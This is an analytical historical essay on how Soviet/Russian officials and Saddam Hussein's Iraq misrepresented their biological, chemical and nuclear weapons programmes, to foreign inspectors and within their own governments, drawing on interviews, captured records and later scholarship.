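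Russian newspaper readers could learn more than Kuntsevich was willing to say. Three days before the interview, Umnov had written about idle production lines for biological weapons at Berdsk, Omutninsk and Stepnogorsk, and at three more plants under the agriculture and health ministries. He relied on anonymous informants who had signed secrecy pledges, and he wrongly dated the first foreign inspections to 1989. But his account of the production lines is close to that of Leitenberg, who counts at least seven or eight such plants and estimates that together they could have produced thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order.

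Asked how Russia would destroy its biological weapons, Kuntsevich said, "We did not have stockpiles", explaining that such weapons do not keep for long. This may have been true of 1992, but it was false of earlier years, since Politburo members had discussed destroying the stocks from 1986 onwards. His answer also missed the point, because a state whose agents spoil quickly has good reason to keep factories like these ready instead of stocks.

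Kuntsevich was evasive about Sverdlovsk too. He acknowledged that the military facility there had worked on anthrax, but argued that an accident would have made people ill in the facility's own settlement, and that nobody there had fallen ill. This argument is weak because the wind could have carried the spores away from the settlement, and the victims did live downwind. He said the experts had several explanations and that his committee would study them, although his president had already given the explanation in a national newspaper.

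Kuntsevich was harsher about Pasechnik, saying he had "invented a lot in order to bump up his price". Yet Kuntsevich himself listed a St Petersburg institute among the places that had developed weapons.

Some of the gaps in the official account may have been honest mistakes. Umnov reported that people at the institutes had destroyed the last remaining papers at the end of 1991 or early in 1992, and had hidden valuable equipment in metal containers at unknown locations. An official who joined the committee that spring could have searched the files in good faith and found very little. But missing files would not explain the gaps concerning Biopreparat, whose existence and address were public.

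### The Trilateral Statement

By late summer the United States and Britain had concluded that the programme was still going on. Their officials met a Russian delegation in Moscow on 10 and 11 September, and the three governments issued a joint statement, usually called the Trilateral Statement.

In the statement, Russia reported that it had ended offensive research, dismantled experimental production lines and closed its test site. It said it had also halved the number of people in military biological programmes and cut research funding by 30 per cent. The statement gave no starting figures for staff or money, so the other two governments could not tell how much remained. Russia promised to clarify Form F and to provide further information about the dismantling on request.

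The provisions on visits were stronger, at least for civilian sites. Russia agreed to let American and British experts visit any non-military biological site at any time, take samples and interview staff, and it would later receive the same rights. Yeltsin also ordered an investigation of Pasechnik's old institute and invited foreign experts to take part. This was welcome, but it conceded fairly little because Pasechnik had told the British about the institute three years before.

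For military sites, the three governments agreed only to set up a working group on reciprocal visits. Leitenberg seems generous in describing the statement as a Russian commitment to open the Defence Ministry's weapons facilities. A deputy foreign minister, Grigory Berdennikov, led the Russian delegation, which left the most sensitive question to later talks in which the military would have a say.

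Reciprocity was fair in principle, and Kuntsevich had insisted on it. It also gave Russian negotiators a respectable way to delay, since they could answer any request to see Kirov by asking to see an American or British laboratory. Another working group was to decide what equipment or spare capacity did not fit a facility's stated purpose. That question was technically hard and easy to dispute, because vaccine makers and weapons makers both grow germs in large vessels. In 1999 Yevstigneyev was still saying that Russia and the West had no final agreement on what counted as biological weapons.

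According to Leitenberg, Russian negotiators undermined the talks from 1993 until they ended in 1996. Russians had visited suspected American and British sites by then, as Yevstigneyev confirmed, but the three Defence Ministry institutes stayed closed. The civilian institutes opened up further, mainly because the United States and the European Union gained access by paying to convert them to peaceful work, an arrangement the military institutes did not make.

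### Could Yeltsin have done more?

Leitenberg says that Yeltsin did none of the things he had promised, apparently thought a decree would be enough, and then "simply washed his hands of the issue" despite repeated appeals from President Clinton. "None" is too strong if the steps in the Trilateral Statement were even partly real. Yeltsin did sign a decree, and the ministry did abolish the directorate. But he had also promised to dismiss the men who ran the programme, and Leitenberg says they kept their positions. This is the most damaging point, because a president can check whether a general has been dismissed much more easily than whether a secret laboratory has stopped its research.

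Yeltsin may have been too weak to insist. The army was in poor condition, and he was already asking a great deal of it. In September 1992 a deputy defence minister, Boris Gromov, said that 56,000 of the troops due to leave neighbouring countries had no homes to return to. A year later Yeltsin needed the army's help to defeat his own parliament. Fighting the generals over biological laboratories would have been risky, and few Russian voters would have rewarded him for winning.

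However, weakness does not explain why Yeltsin appointed Kuntsevich. The committee was new and answered to the president, so he could have chosen a civilian scientist, or at least had one serve alongside the general. He could also have corrected what Kuntsevich said about Sverdlovsk, at little risk to himself after his own interview. Yeltsin seems more likely to have stopped paying attention than to have tried and failed.

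Yeltsin's admission about the old regime also served two immediate aims. *The First Months of U.S. Relations with the New Russia, 1992* (National Security Archive, 2023) describes documents that show he was eager for dramatic arms control deals that would exceed Gorbachev's offers, and for American support for Russia as the Soviet Union's successor. Getting inspectors into Kirov would have taken longer and given him less to announce.

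Most plausibly, Yeltsin meant what he said in the spring of 1992 and greatly overestimated what a decree could do. If he then told foreign leaders that the programme was over, he may well have been sincere. By September he had good reason to doubt it, because two friendly governments were telling him that the work continued. His later inaction looks like a mixture of weakness and deliberate ignorance, though the balance is hard to judge without records of what his generals told him. He left the contents of the declaration to people with an interest in keeping it short, but he does not seem to have approved a false one to protect the weapons.

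### From admission to denial

The official story was changing while Yeltsin was still president. In a 1999 interview, General Yevstigneyev said that the old directorate had developed protection against biological weapons and had prepared an "adequate response" to foreign programmes. Its staff had drawn up a list of about 37 dangerous agents, using intelligence reports, popular books and research by SIPRI, a Swedish peace institute. He argued that they had to copy the weapons to design defences. They therefore learned to grow and stabilise the germs, built delivery systems and made individual bombs based on American designs, which they tested on animals in the Aral Sea.

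Yevstigneyev still called this work "the offensive part" of the programme and said that it ended in 1992. But he presented it as a by-product of defence, and he described the order to create weapons as partly a bluff by the Soviet leadership. The legal argument fails because the convention allows small quantities of germs for protective purposes but makes no such exception for weapons designed to spread them in war. He also contradicted himself about stockpiles, saying that there had been no strategic reserves "except those for toxins" and, in his next answer, that the Soviet Union had not stockpiled toxins either.

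Zilinskas reports that after Vladimir Putin became president in 2000, senior officials dropped even the partial admission and said the programme had been strictly defensive. By 2012 Russia's official position was that the Soviet Union had never had an offensive programme, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Russia had also made it a crime to disclose information about the programme. Younger Russian officials may sincerely believe the denial, since the people who could correct them risk prosecution.

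The Russian government also says that it has no biological weapons today and does no illegal work on them, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*. The US State Department, however, found that Russia had failed to comply with the convention, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* reported, and has assessed since 2021 that Russia maintains an offensive programme. Its latest compliance report (State Department, 2025) again includes Russia in the chapter on the convention, along with China, North Korea and Iran.

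Leitenberg and Zilinskas were more cautious in 2012. They thought Russia might have kept parts of the old programme, but also that the situation might be better than people feared, because outsiders did not know what had happened inside the three military institutes since 1992.

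## Iraq: what Saddam Hussein was told about his own forces and weapons

Under Saddam Hussein, Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran and its own Kurds in the 1980s. After it lost the Gulf War in 1991, the United Nations kept it under sanctions and sent inspectors to make sure it gave up its chemical, biological and nuclear programmes. Iraq at first hid some of its weapons from the inspectors and later destroyed them in secret. By 2002 its claim to have no such weapons was essentially true, unlike the denials made under Gorbachev and Yeltsin, but the American and British governments did not believe it. They invaded in March 2003 and found none.

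There is good evidence that Iraqi officials lied to Saddam Hussein about the state of his army, but very little that anyone fooled him about chemical or biological weapons. Officials told investigators that everyone had lied to him about the army. They also said that Saddam had left his own officials unsure whether Iraq still had banned weapons. Their uncertainty does not show that Saddam himself was misinformed about what weapons he had.

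### The Iraqi Perspectives Project

The main source on the lying is U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Iraqi Perspectives Project* (2006), a history of the 2003 war as Iraq's leaders saw it. A small team led by the military analyst Kevin Woods worked on it for two years, interviewing dozens of senior Iraqi soldiers and politicians and using thousands of captured documents. They also had recordings of Saddam's meetings, a kind of source that historians of most dictatorships never get.

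The team wanted to know why the Iraqi army had fought so badly. It said it "did not explicitly address" banned weapons, which it left to the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led investigation with more than 1,200 specialists. But it devoted several pages to what Iraqi leaders had believed about those weapons, and the evidence in these pages is weaker than in much of the rest of its report.

The study's evidence varies in quality. A tape or a signed letter from the 1990s is hard to dispute. Much of the rest is what defeated men told their American captors, and many footnotes cite only a "Classified Intelligence Report", which outsiders cannot check. Two of the most striking stories come from Lieutenant General Raad Hamdani, who commanded a corps of the Republican Guard, Iraq's best-equipped force. Hamdani usually describes himself as the officer who saw the danger and said so. His interviewers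 clearly thought highly of him, and he may well have been right, but a defeated general would also want to be remembered this way.

### Good news for the president

Hamdani was the first of three officers to speak at a military conference that Saddam attended on 23 December 1995. He argued that the Americans could see and destroy any large unit from the air, so Iraq should give up its heavy mechanised forces and prepare light infantry for a guerrilla war. Saddam was furious. He called Hamdani a mental hostage of American thinking, pointed at the assembled officers and said that if Hamdani were right, they would all be dead. The other two speakers had planned to say something similar, but changed their reports. The air force was due to present a study about two days later. It had concluded in the study that it would be finished by the end of 1996 for lack of spare parts and training. According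 to Hamdani, it rewrote the study to say that its capability would increase.

U.S. Joint Forces Command suspects that Saddam's anger was more theatrical than real. He had commissioned studies of how other countries had fought the Americans, and a senior Vietnamese general came to Iraq in secret that same year to compare experiences. But Saddam could not allow an officer to imply, in front of a hall full of officers, that Iraq had lost the Gulf War. The men in the hall could not tell whether his anger was genuine, and trying to find out would have been reckless.

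In December 2002, a few months before the invasion, some senior Republican Guard commanders decided to tell Saddam how unready their forces were. Shortly before the meeting, his personal secretary instructed them to show high morale. "You must make him happy," he told them, and they lied to Saddam. After the war, the secretary said Saddam had been largely unaware of the army's weaknesses, and other officials said the secretary was partly responsible for that.

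Earlier in his rule Saddam had visited units and talked to ordinary soldiers, but later he depended on written reports. In one that survives, from November 2002, his defence minister, Sultan Hashim, told him that an exercise called Golden Falcon had been the widest and most successful of its kind. Woods's team found no sign that the two corps involved had carried out any significant manoeuvres. The letter is better evidence than Hamdani's recollections because it was written at the time and has the minister's name on it. Sultan Hashim had commanded brigades, divisions and corps over forty years, and his peers considered him one of Iraq's ablest soldiers, so he is unlikely to have mistaken a paper exercise for a real one.

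Even Saddam's son Qusay misled him about the state of his forces. In late 2000 Saddam learned that about seventy military vehicles did not run and told Qusay to fix the problem. Republican Guard mechanics took the money for repairs and produced two rows of freshly painted vehicles. When inspectors asked drivers to move them, none would start. Qusay had already told his father that the vehicles were working, so he ordered his staff not to tell Saddam otherwise. This story comes from one unnamed official, but it is a believable example of how a false report can become permanent. Qusay may have believed the report when he first passed it on, but by the time he learned the truth, correcting it would have meant admitting his own mistake.

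Officials who told Saddam the truth risked prison or death. He imprisoned a brigadier general for over a year for suggesting that American tanks might be better than Iraqi ones. In 1982, during the war with Iran, he asked his ministers for candid advice, and the health minister suggested that he step down temporarily. The minister's wife received his body in pieces the next day. In 1998 the Fedayeen Saddam, a paramilitary force, adopted written rules under which a section commander would face execution if his section was defeated, a platoon commander if he lost two sections, and so on up to area commanders. Commanders could therefore incriminate themselves by reporting a defeat honestly.

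Saddam did not always punish candour. In October 1994, when he wanted to invade Kuwait a second time, several division commanders gently warned him that their forces could not yet fight the Americans. He considered imprisoning the most outspoken of them but in the end only told him not to read so much. Hamdani was humiliated in 1995 but later commanded a corps. This unpredictability may have silenced more people than consistent brutality would have, because nobody could tell in advance which truths were safe to say.

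By March 2003 local officials were making claims that were easy to disprove. A deputy of the commander responsible for the towns along the central Euphrates inspected part of the region on 10 March and found its trenches, kitchens and sand tables "all good and ready". Two weeks later, with the war under way, a retired head of the navy visited As-Samawa, one of those towns. The defence minister had sent him to advise on the ground campaign. Officials of the ruling Ba'ath Party told him that they had started with 120,000 fighters and still had 30,000 loyal ones, but he could not find 3,000. Positions meant for about 200 men held fewer than 50, and the officials said the rest were at home or changing shifts.

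Saddam had many other informants. At least five security organisations watched each senior commander, and Hamdani invited all the known spies to his staff meetings so that none of them would report a secret gathering. But the spies were looking for disloyalty, so they could tell Saddam which officers had been talking to each other and seem to have told him much less about whether the tanks worked.

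### Wonder weapons

It was even easier to lie about weapons that did not yet exist. Sanctions had left the army short of spare parts, and Saddam hoped that new inventions would make up for its weakness. He relied for these on the Military Industrialization Commission, which ran Iraq's arms industry. Its annual report for 2002–2003 listed more than 170 research projects worth over 320 million dinars.

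Some of the projects were absurd. In late 2002 Saddam ordered the commission to give a young hacker nicknamed "Usama" anything he needed to infect American reconnaissance satellites with a computer virus. Academics and other outsiders also competed for Saddam's attention. If he liked an idea, he rewarded its inventor with money and a new car, and ordered the commission to pay for the work. The commission's chief complained that this gave badly paid professors a "perverse incentive" to exaggerate their results.

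Other witnesses blamed the commission. One senior official alleged that its leaders were so afraid of Saddam that they accepted orders for weapons they knew Iraq could not build, then faked plans and designs when he asked about progress. Tariq Aziz, one of Saddam's closest colleagues, called the people at the commission liars who made up special weapons to get money and cars. The navy asked the commission for missile boats. Two years later, the navy had no boats, and the commission had made the launchers but not the missiles.

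These witnesses disagree about where the lying began, and each blames somebody else. But they agree that Saddam rewarded people for promising weapons and had nobody independent to check whether the weapons existed. An engineer who honestly said a project was impossible would have lost his funding to somebody who said it was nearly finished.

### How badly was Saddam misled?

The lies probably fooled Saddam less than his officials thought. According to the head of the air force, Saddam decided about two months before the invasion that the air force should not fight, and ordered commanders to hide the aircraft. He apparently reasoned that they would be worse than useless against the Americans. So he had worked out on his own roughly what the air force had cut from its study in 1995.

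Saddam also accepted, at least once, an official's bad news about a kind of weapons project he favoured. In 1997 he set up a secret unit whose tasks included building remote-controlled boats full of explosives to use against American ships in the Persian Gulf. The Washington Times (2005) reports that he agreed to cancel the boats after his intelligence chief told him that the goal was impossible.

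Saddam's worst misjudgement was believing that the United States would not send an army to Baghdad, and false readiness reports had little to do with it. He expected France and Russia to prevent a war, and he thought the Americans were too afraid of casualties to fight one on the ground. He had also banned analysis that might have corrected him. In a recording from the autumn of 1990, he told his advisers that he had forbidden the intelligence services to draw conclusions about America from the press, because analysis of that kind "is my specialty".

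This is close to deliberate ignorance, except that Saddam seems to have thought he already knew the answer. False reports probably did deceive him about the readiness of particular units, but his own conduct over twenty years had led his officers to write them.

### From broken trucks to banned weapons

Witnesses who describe what Saddam said in private about banned weapons report him saying that there were none. This suggests that frightened scientists had not convinced him he had a secret arsenal. Officials certainly exaggerated whatever they thought he wanted, and if they had done so with nerve gas as they did with new missiles, he would have come to believe in stocks that did not exist. But none of the stories about professors, hackers and painted vehicles involves chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

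One of these witnesses is Ali Hassan al-Majid, Saddam's cousin, known as "Chemical Ali" for gassing Kurdish civilians in 1987. He recalled a meeting where somebody asked Saddam whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Saddam told members of the Revolutionary Command Council, the regime's top body, that it did not. Saddam then rejected a suggestion to remove all doubt about the weapons, because this would show Israel that Iraq was defenceless and might encourage an attack. Al-Majid was convinced that the weapons were gone, but claimed that many in the ruling circle had always believed otherwise.

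Dupuis makes a stronger claim in *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts*, that captured documents show Saddam kept many of his closest advisers uninformed. This overstates the evidence, because the story about Israel comes from al-Majid's testimony, not a document, and in it Saddam told his colleagues the truth.

For months after the war, several senior officials still thought that Iraq might have had hidden weapons, though they insisted that they had no direct knowledge of any. They pointed out that Iraq had used such weapons before and might need them again against Iran. They also knew that the state was so secretive that another unit could have had them without their hearing of it. At least one official concluded from the confidence of Western governments, particularly the CIA, that they must know something.

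At a public meeting, transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Saddam's Delusions*, Woods explained how he got such answers. No Iraqi officer he spoke to claimed to know personally of any banned weapons. When he then asked whether they could have existed without the officer's knowledge, a significant number replied, "Of course". This is a reasonable answer to a hypothetical question, and most officials in any secretive government would probably give it. It shows that the officers could not rule the weapons out, but it is much weaker evidence that they had believed in them before the war.

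The belief that Saddam was bluffing about having weapons of mass destruction also deserves caution. U.S. Joint Forces Command argues that he found it impossible to give up the illusion of having them, partly because it was so well received in the Arab world. It quotes a boast he made to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat about striking Israel with chemical weapons. But he made the boast in April 1990, when Iraq did have chemical weapons, so it is very little evidence of whether he was pretending to have them ten years later.

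### The minister's story

The Iraq Survey Group reported in 2004 that Saddam had run weapons policy himself and had deliberately withheld information about it from his aides. On this account, his subordinates, rather than Saddam himself, lacked full knowledge.

The group's head, Charles Duelfer, filed an addendum the following year that complicates this. Much of it came from Abdullah al-Mullah Huwaysh, the minister in charge of Iraq's arms industry from 1997 until the invasion. According to The Washington Times, Saddam asked Huwaysh in 2001 how long it would take to resume making chemical agents. Huwaysh answered that Iraq could produce mustard gas almost immediately, but that the nerve agents VX and sarin would take much longer. About a year later, Saddam asked him, "Do you have any programs going on that I don't know about?"

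If Saddam controlled weapons policy completely, this was an odd thing to ask. He may have been testing Huwaysh's loyalty, or hinting that he would accept such a programme. He may also have meant the question literally. By 2002 an undeclared programme could have given the Americans their reason to invade, and Saddam had many ambitious subordinates who might have started one in the hope of a reward. All of these explanations are plausible, and the only evidence is one prisoner's recollection.

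Even on the literal reading, Saddam was asking about programmes, not a stockpile, and a programme might be only a few chemists with a budget. His question a year earlier makes little sense if he believed he already had a usable chemical arsenal. Huwaysh also told the investigators that, as far as he could determine, nobody in the regime had restarted production of banned weapons before the war. So if Saddam was worried that somebody was hiding a programme from him, he seems to have been mistaken.

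Saddam had reason to worry that a subordinate could hide a project from him with the same methods he used to hide projects from inspectors. In 2002 he ordered Huwaysh to start work on a ballistic missile with a range of more than 300 miles, which UN resolutions forbade, and he allowed no documents or phone calls about it. Such secrecy keeps a programme from inspectors, but it also leaves no records that the president or a successor could later check to learn what people had been doing.

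Saddam also deserves less credit for honesty because of the missile order. He had just told a minister to violate the UN's demands, so he knew that Iraq was not fully complying with them. His claim to have no chemical or biological weapons could still have been true and sincere.

### Did Saddam tell his officials the truth?

In *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood*, Helfont (2023) argues that Iraqi records clearly show Saddam repeatedly telling his subordinates that the weapons were gone. American forces and Iraqi dissidents seized millions of pages of these records after the invasion. At a closed meeting of the regime's leaders in the late 1990s, Saddam said, "We have nothing; not even one screw." Helfont therefore rejects the idea that Saddam left his own side unsure about the weapons. He adds that scholars have found no trace in the records of a plan to deter Iran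 or anyone else by keeping them in doubt.

The best-known phrase for such a plan, "deterrence by doubt", came from an Iraqi general who later retracted it. He explained that Western media reports had influenced him and that Saddam had never hinted at having the weapons. His retraction and the official's deference to the CIA suggest that some of the evidence was circular. Western governments announced that Iraq had hidden weapons, Iraqi officers wondered whether this was true, and American interviewers then recorded their doubts as information about Saddam's strategy.

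Helfont also thinks the generals had reason to mislead their interviewers, since they wanted to clear themselves of crimes committed under the old regime. This is a fair warning, but that motive does not explain everything they said. A general could protect himself by saying he knew nothing about chemical weapons. He gained little by adding that Iraq might have had some, unless he was trying to please interrogators whose government had gone to war over them.

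Helfont's strongest evidence is the remark about the screw, because Saddam made it in private, long before anybody could blame him for the 2003 war, and a false denial to the men around him would have gained him little. But he began by saying "you might think we still have hidden chemical weapons", so he evidently expected some of the regime's own leaders to doubt him. They had good reason to, since Iraq had hidden weapons after 1991 and officials routinely lied to one another.

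Saddam's statement to the leadership may also not have reached the generals. Helfont cites work by Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a specialist on weapons proliferation, who attributes the ambiguity to incompetence rather than calculation. Senior leaders, including Saddam, struggled to communicate their policies to lower-ranking officials, who then said and did contradictory things. This would explain al-Majid's claim that doubts persisted, even if Saddam did not encourage them.

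Helfont's case is weaker on al-Majid's story about Israel. A lack of documents cannot disprove it, because Saddam could have had a single conversation in which he refused to remove all doubt about Iraq's weapons, much as he ordered the missile without writing anything down. However, refusing to reassure an enemy is much less than a strategy of pretending to have weapons, and Iraq had been telling the world for a decade that it had none.

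Saddam also had a simpler reason to withhold full cooperation. Helfont describes research by Gregory Koblentz on the Special Security Organization, which protected Saddam from coups by spying on party members and other spies. Saddam had put it in charge of hiding weapons after the Gulf War. To prove that the hiding had stopped, he would have had to open the organization to inspectors, and American intelligence had penetrated the inspection effort while Washington was trying to overthrow him. He could have refused for that reason even if he had no weapons.

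### Who was unsure, and about what

Saddam almost certainly knew by the late 1990s that Iraq had no usable stock of chemical or biological weapons. Al-Majid's testimony and the seized records, two very different sources, agree on this, and Huwaysh's recollections are consistent with it. Any doubts Saddam had in 2002 were about whether somebody had started weapons work without telling him, or whether an inspector might find leftovers.

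Iraqi officials were seriously concerned about what remained of the old weapons programs. When Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons effort, defected in August 1995, officials panicked and destroyed documents, equipment and facilities without keeping clear records. Woods said at the Council on Foreign Relations that "nobody in the whole system seemed to know all the parts of the system," and that on the eve of the war officials were still unsure whether every site was clean, including the soil and the old manuals. So even if Saddam knew he had no weapons, he could not guarantee what an inspector would find in a particular warehouse.

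The Americans overheard one Republican Guard commander telling another to remove the words "nerve agents" from their wireless instructions. Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, played the conversation to the United Nations in February 2003 as evidence that Iraq was hiding such agents. US Joint Forces Command concluded that the officers had been trying to get rid of traces of old weapons to comply with UN resolutions.

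A Ba'ath Party memorandum from January 2003 also suggests that the party's leaders did not think Iraq was hiding banned weapons. It warned security officials that the Americans planned to smuggle chemical agents or mobile laboratories into Iraq for the inspectors to find, and ordered searches of trucks, containers and warehouses. The party could have sent this as propaganda, but the searches would have been a strange use of manpower if its leaders had thought the warehouses already held such weapons.

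Many generals and ministers outside the small group that had handled Iraq's banned weapons could not rule out a hidden stock in 2003, and some still wondered after the Americans had searched the country. They may have disbelieved Saddam's denials or never heard them. If one of these men had signed a statement that Iraq had no banned weapons, he would not have known that it was true.

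## Iraq: disclosure orders that officials did not carry out

Iraq's first declarations to the United Nations after the Gulf War were lies that Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had planned. By early 2003 Iraq's leaders were ordering full cooperation with UN inspectors, but some officials did not obey.

Much of what outsiders know about this comes from the proliferation specialist Braut-Hegghammer. *Cheaters Dilemma*, a lecture Braut-Hegghammer gave at Oxford in 2023, drew on captured Iraqi records and the private papers of Iraqi scientists, Iraqi officials and UN inspectors.

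### Declaring only what outsiders already knew

Security Council Resolution 687 set the terms of the ceasefire in April 1991. Iraq had to give up its banned weapons completely and verifiably, and to admit inspectors who could go anywhere. The IAEA took charge of the nuclear programme, and a new body, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), took charge of the chemical, biological and missile programmes. In return, the Security Council could lift the sanctions it had imposed when Iraq invaded Kuwait. But the resolution did not make this automatic, and several of the governments that would decide had just fought a war against Iraq. In late 1991 Tariq Aziz, who served at different times as foreign minister and deputy prime minister, told his colleagues that the country was collapsing and asked them for ideas on getting rid of the sanctions.

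Kamel planned the first declarations with the senior weapons scientists. They advised him to admit everything at once, because nobody could hide programmes with thousands of employees and large buildings from inspectors with unlimited access. After considering everything from full cooperation to none, Kamel decided that Iraq would declare only what he thought the outside world already knew, answer questions narrowly and let the inspectors work out the rest. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025) quotes his instruction to Jafar Jafar, the scientist preparing the nuclear disclosure: "Don't write about anything except the activities that are known already."

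Pauly says that Saddam followed Kamel's advice and ordered a broad cover-up. The 1991 declarations were therefore official policy, and Saddam could not blame his subordinates for them.

Iraq had used chemical weapons and missiles against Iran, so it could not hide much about either. Outsiders knew far less about the biological and nuclear programmes, and Kamel ordered officials to remove all traces of them before the inspectors arrived. The intelligence services had a few weeks to invent innocent purposes for big facilities, and they complained in memos that they could not keep up these cover stories for months. Mahdi Obeidi, the head of centrifuge research, had to strip his uranium enrichment laboratory at Rashdiya to its frame, remove the topsoil and build an exact replica that would show no trace of enriched uranium, according to Pauly.

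The intelligence services were right to worry. In mid-1991 a team led by the inspector David Kay photographed a convoy of 85 trucks loaded with equipment that had no use outside a nuclear weapons programme. The Security Council sent a delegation to Baghdad that included Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA. Blix offered the Iraqis a graceful excuse by suggesting that they had perhaps read the resolution differently and thought they did not need to declare such equipment. They replied that Iraq had no nuclear weapons programme.

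Iraq's embassy in Vienna, where the IAEA is based, then hinted that scientists might have carried out some activities without the government's knowledge. This was false. Saddam had given the order to explore nuclear weapons after he came to power in 1979, and Kamel had ordered a crash effort to build a bomb in 1990. Some of the diplomats may not have known this, but their leaders did. Blaming the scientists was tempting because it would have let Iraq admit what the photographs showed while protecting Saddam. Within days Iraq dropped the excuse and admitted the programme.

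The same thing happened repeatedly over the next few years. Inspectors produced evidence, and Iraq admitted only what they could prove. American officials called this "cheat and retreat".

### Weapons destroyed without witnesses

Iraq still had thousands of chemical weapons and some biological ones that the inspectors had not found. Resolution 687 required Iraq to hand them over. Instead, in 1991, Iraqi personnel secretly burned them, blew them up or poured the chemicals into the ground, and destroyed most of the relevant records. A later CIA review, which Pauly quotes, concluded that the Iraqis wanted to make their earlier false denials correct "in a legalistic sense" by getting rid of the weapons.

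The secret destruction made it impossible for Iraq to prove that it had disarmed, because UNSCOM's inspectors tried to trace every rocket and warhead from production to use or destruction. If a government says that it made 1,000 shells, fired 600, gave 250 to the inspectors and secretly blew up the other 150, the inspectors can count only the 250. Fragments in a pit may show that shells exploded there, but not whether there were 150 or 120. Without production records, the inspectors cannot even be sure that the original total was 1,000, so the government cannot prove that it has no shells left, even if its account is true.

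Iraq began to admit the secret destruction in 1992. Its officials said they had feared an attack if they admitted to still more weapons, including some unknown abroad. Braut-Hegghammer notes that several of them gave this explanation independently. This makes it more believable, although colleagues who had worked together for years could easily have settled on the same story.

Disclosure was also difficult for the biological weapons because a convincing account of their destruction would have required testimony from the people senior officials most wanted to protect. The security services had carried out much of the destruction, and in earlier years Iraq had tested these weapons on political prisoners. When senior officials discussed among themselves what they might have to answer for, they often mentioned the Nuremberg trials.

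After his capture, Saddam conceded that destroying the weapons without UN supervision had been a mistake. When his American interrogators asked whether not disclosing everything had also been a mistake, he called this a very good question and did not answer.

In October 1991 the CIA judged that Iraq was hiding things mainly to preserve its options for the future, and only secondarily because it feared exposing its past. This was reasonable at the time. Obeidi recalled that Saddam had wanted to resume the centrifuge work immediately after the war. Braut-Hegghammer criticises the CIA for never seriously reconsidering its view, even though UN inspectors were privately telling Washington and London by 1992 that Iraq was no longer a threat and that only the accounting remained. In a January 2006 review obtained by the National Security Archive (2012), the CIA blamed analysts for failing to look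 at Iraq's behaviour "through an Iraqi prism".

### The partial confession of 1995

In early 1995 UNSCOM showed Iraq concrete evidence of a biological weapons programme. Aziz wanted to admit to it, since Iraq had already admitted to almost everything else. Kamel answered that admitting to it would leave Iraq under sanctions forever. For four years Iraq had hidden its biological weapons among its declarations of chemical ones, so a confession would show that those declarations were false too, and the inspectors would reopen every file.

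Pauly quotes from a recording of a meeting in May that year, where Saddam heard from both Aziz and Kamel. Aziz hoped that an admission would win over Russia and France, which were sympathetic to easing the sanctions but could not defend such an obvious gap. Kamel was less rigid than in Braut-Hegghammer's account, and was willing to reveal something about the biological programme, but not that Iraq had put the agents into weapons. He also told Saddam that there was an "unannounced problem" with the nuclear programme, involving teams that were "not known to anyone". So Saddam knew, in some detail, that his government's declarations were incomplete.

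The officials settled on a compromise. On 1 July 1995 Iraq submitted what it called a "full, final, and complete disclosure". According to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war, Iraq admitted in it for the first time that it had produced biological agents in bulk, but denied having put them into weapons. Braut-Hegghammer calls this ridiculous, because no government makes vast quantities of such agents without meaning to use them. None of the officials who negotiated the declaration can have believed it, but it gave Aziz an admission that matched the inspectors' evidence and let Kamel keep the files on weapons closed.

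The compromise lasted about five weeks. Kamel had quarrelled with Saddam's relatives over corruption and other matters, and on 7 August he fled to Jordan. There he told UN inspectors and American intelligence about biological warheads for missiles and the crash effort to build a nuclear bomb, among other things.

Nobody in Baghdad was sure how much Kamel would reveal, and after four years of partial admissions, the government needed a list of what it was still hiding. A week after Kamel left, Husam Amin, the director of the agency that dealt with the inspectors, wrote a report on which weapons programmes Kamel knew about and which of them Iraq had declared.

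Officials then packed microfiches, computer diskettes, videotapes, photographs and some leftover equipment into boxes, and locked them in a henhouse on a farm that Kamel owned. On 18 August a member of the security services hinted to inspectors that they should look there. Putting the boxes on Kamel's farm allowed Iraq to blame the concealment on him alone. As in 1991, Iraq's excuse was that somebody had acted without the government's knowledge. The excuse was false again, since Saddam had sat through the meeting in May. Iraq now admitted, however, that its earlier disclosures had been "deliberately misleading", as the Iraq Inquiry records.

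The CIA later concluded that the handover of documents at the henhouse was a genuine attempt to come clean while saving face, and that Iraq's major concealment efforts ended in 1995. Braut-Hegghammer goes further, saying that officials handed over all the papers they had hidden. That claim is probably too strong, since officials also panicked and destroyed some papers.

Most foreign governments drew the opposite conclusion from the one the CIA later reached. The new papers revealed bombs, missile warheads and spray tanks that inspectors had not suspected, and sceptics on the Security Council took this as proof that Iraq was always hiding something. In November, Aziz told Saddam it was now proven that Iraq had made 200 biological bombs, "and we must prove that they have been destroyed". The secret destruction of 1991 had made this very difficult.

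### The cheater's dilemma

In *Cheater's Dilemma*, Braut-Hegghammer (2020) named the predicament of a government under sanctions that has lied about its weapons and must decide how much more to reveal. The sanctions remain if it keeps denying that it has more to reveal. They probably also remain if it confesses to more, because the confession shows that its earlier declarations were false and makes other governments suspect that it is still hiding something.

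A government can face this dilemma even after it has stopped cheating. Its position is then worse in one respect, because it has no weapons left to surrender and can offer only information about its past lies.

In a passage from her book that appears in *Harrer on Iraqi WMD* (2020), the historian Gudrun Harrer describes an undeclared Iraqi filament-winding machine that inspectors seemed to have forgotten about. Admitting to it would only have made them ask what else Iraq had left out, so silence was quite sensible for an official deciding about that one machine. But Harrer argues that years of admitting only what inspectors would have found anyway had destroyed Iraq's credibility by the time it really tried to disclose everything, between 1996 and 1998.

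The scientists who advised Kamel to admit everything in 1991 look wise in hindsight. Iraq had not yet submitted years of false declarations, and it still had the weapons, so inspectors could have counted them and watched their destruction, leaving Iraq with evidence that they were gone. Even so, this might not have ended the sanctions. In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the US Secretary of State, said that America did not agree with countries that wanted to lift sanctions if Iraq met its weapons obligations.

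Braut-Hegghammer is surprised that the Iraqis kept trying for so long. They had little reason to continue after Albright's statement. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes.

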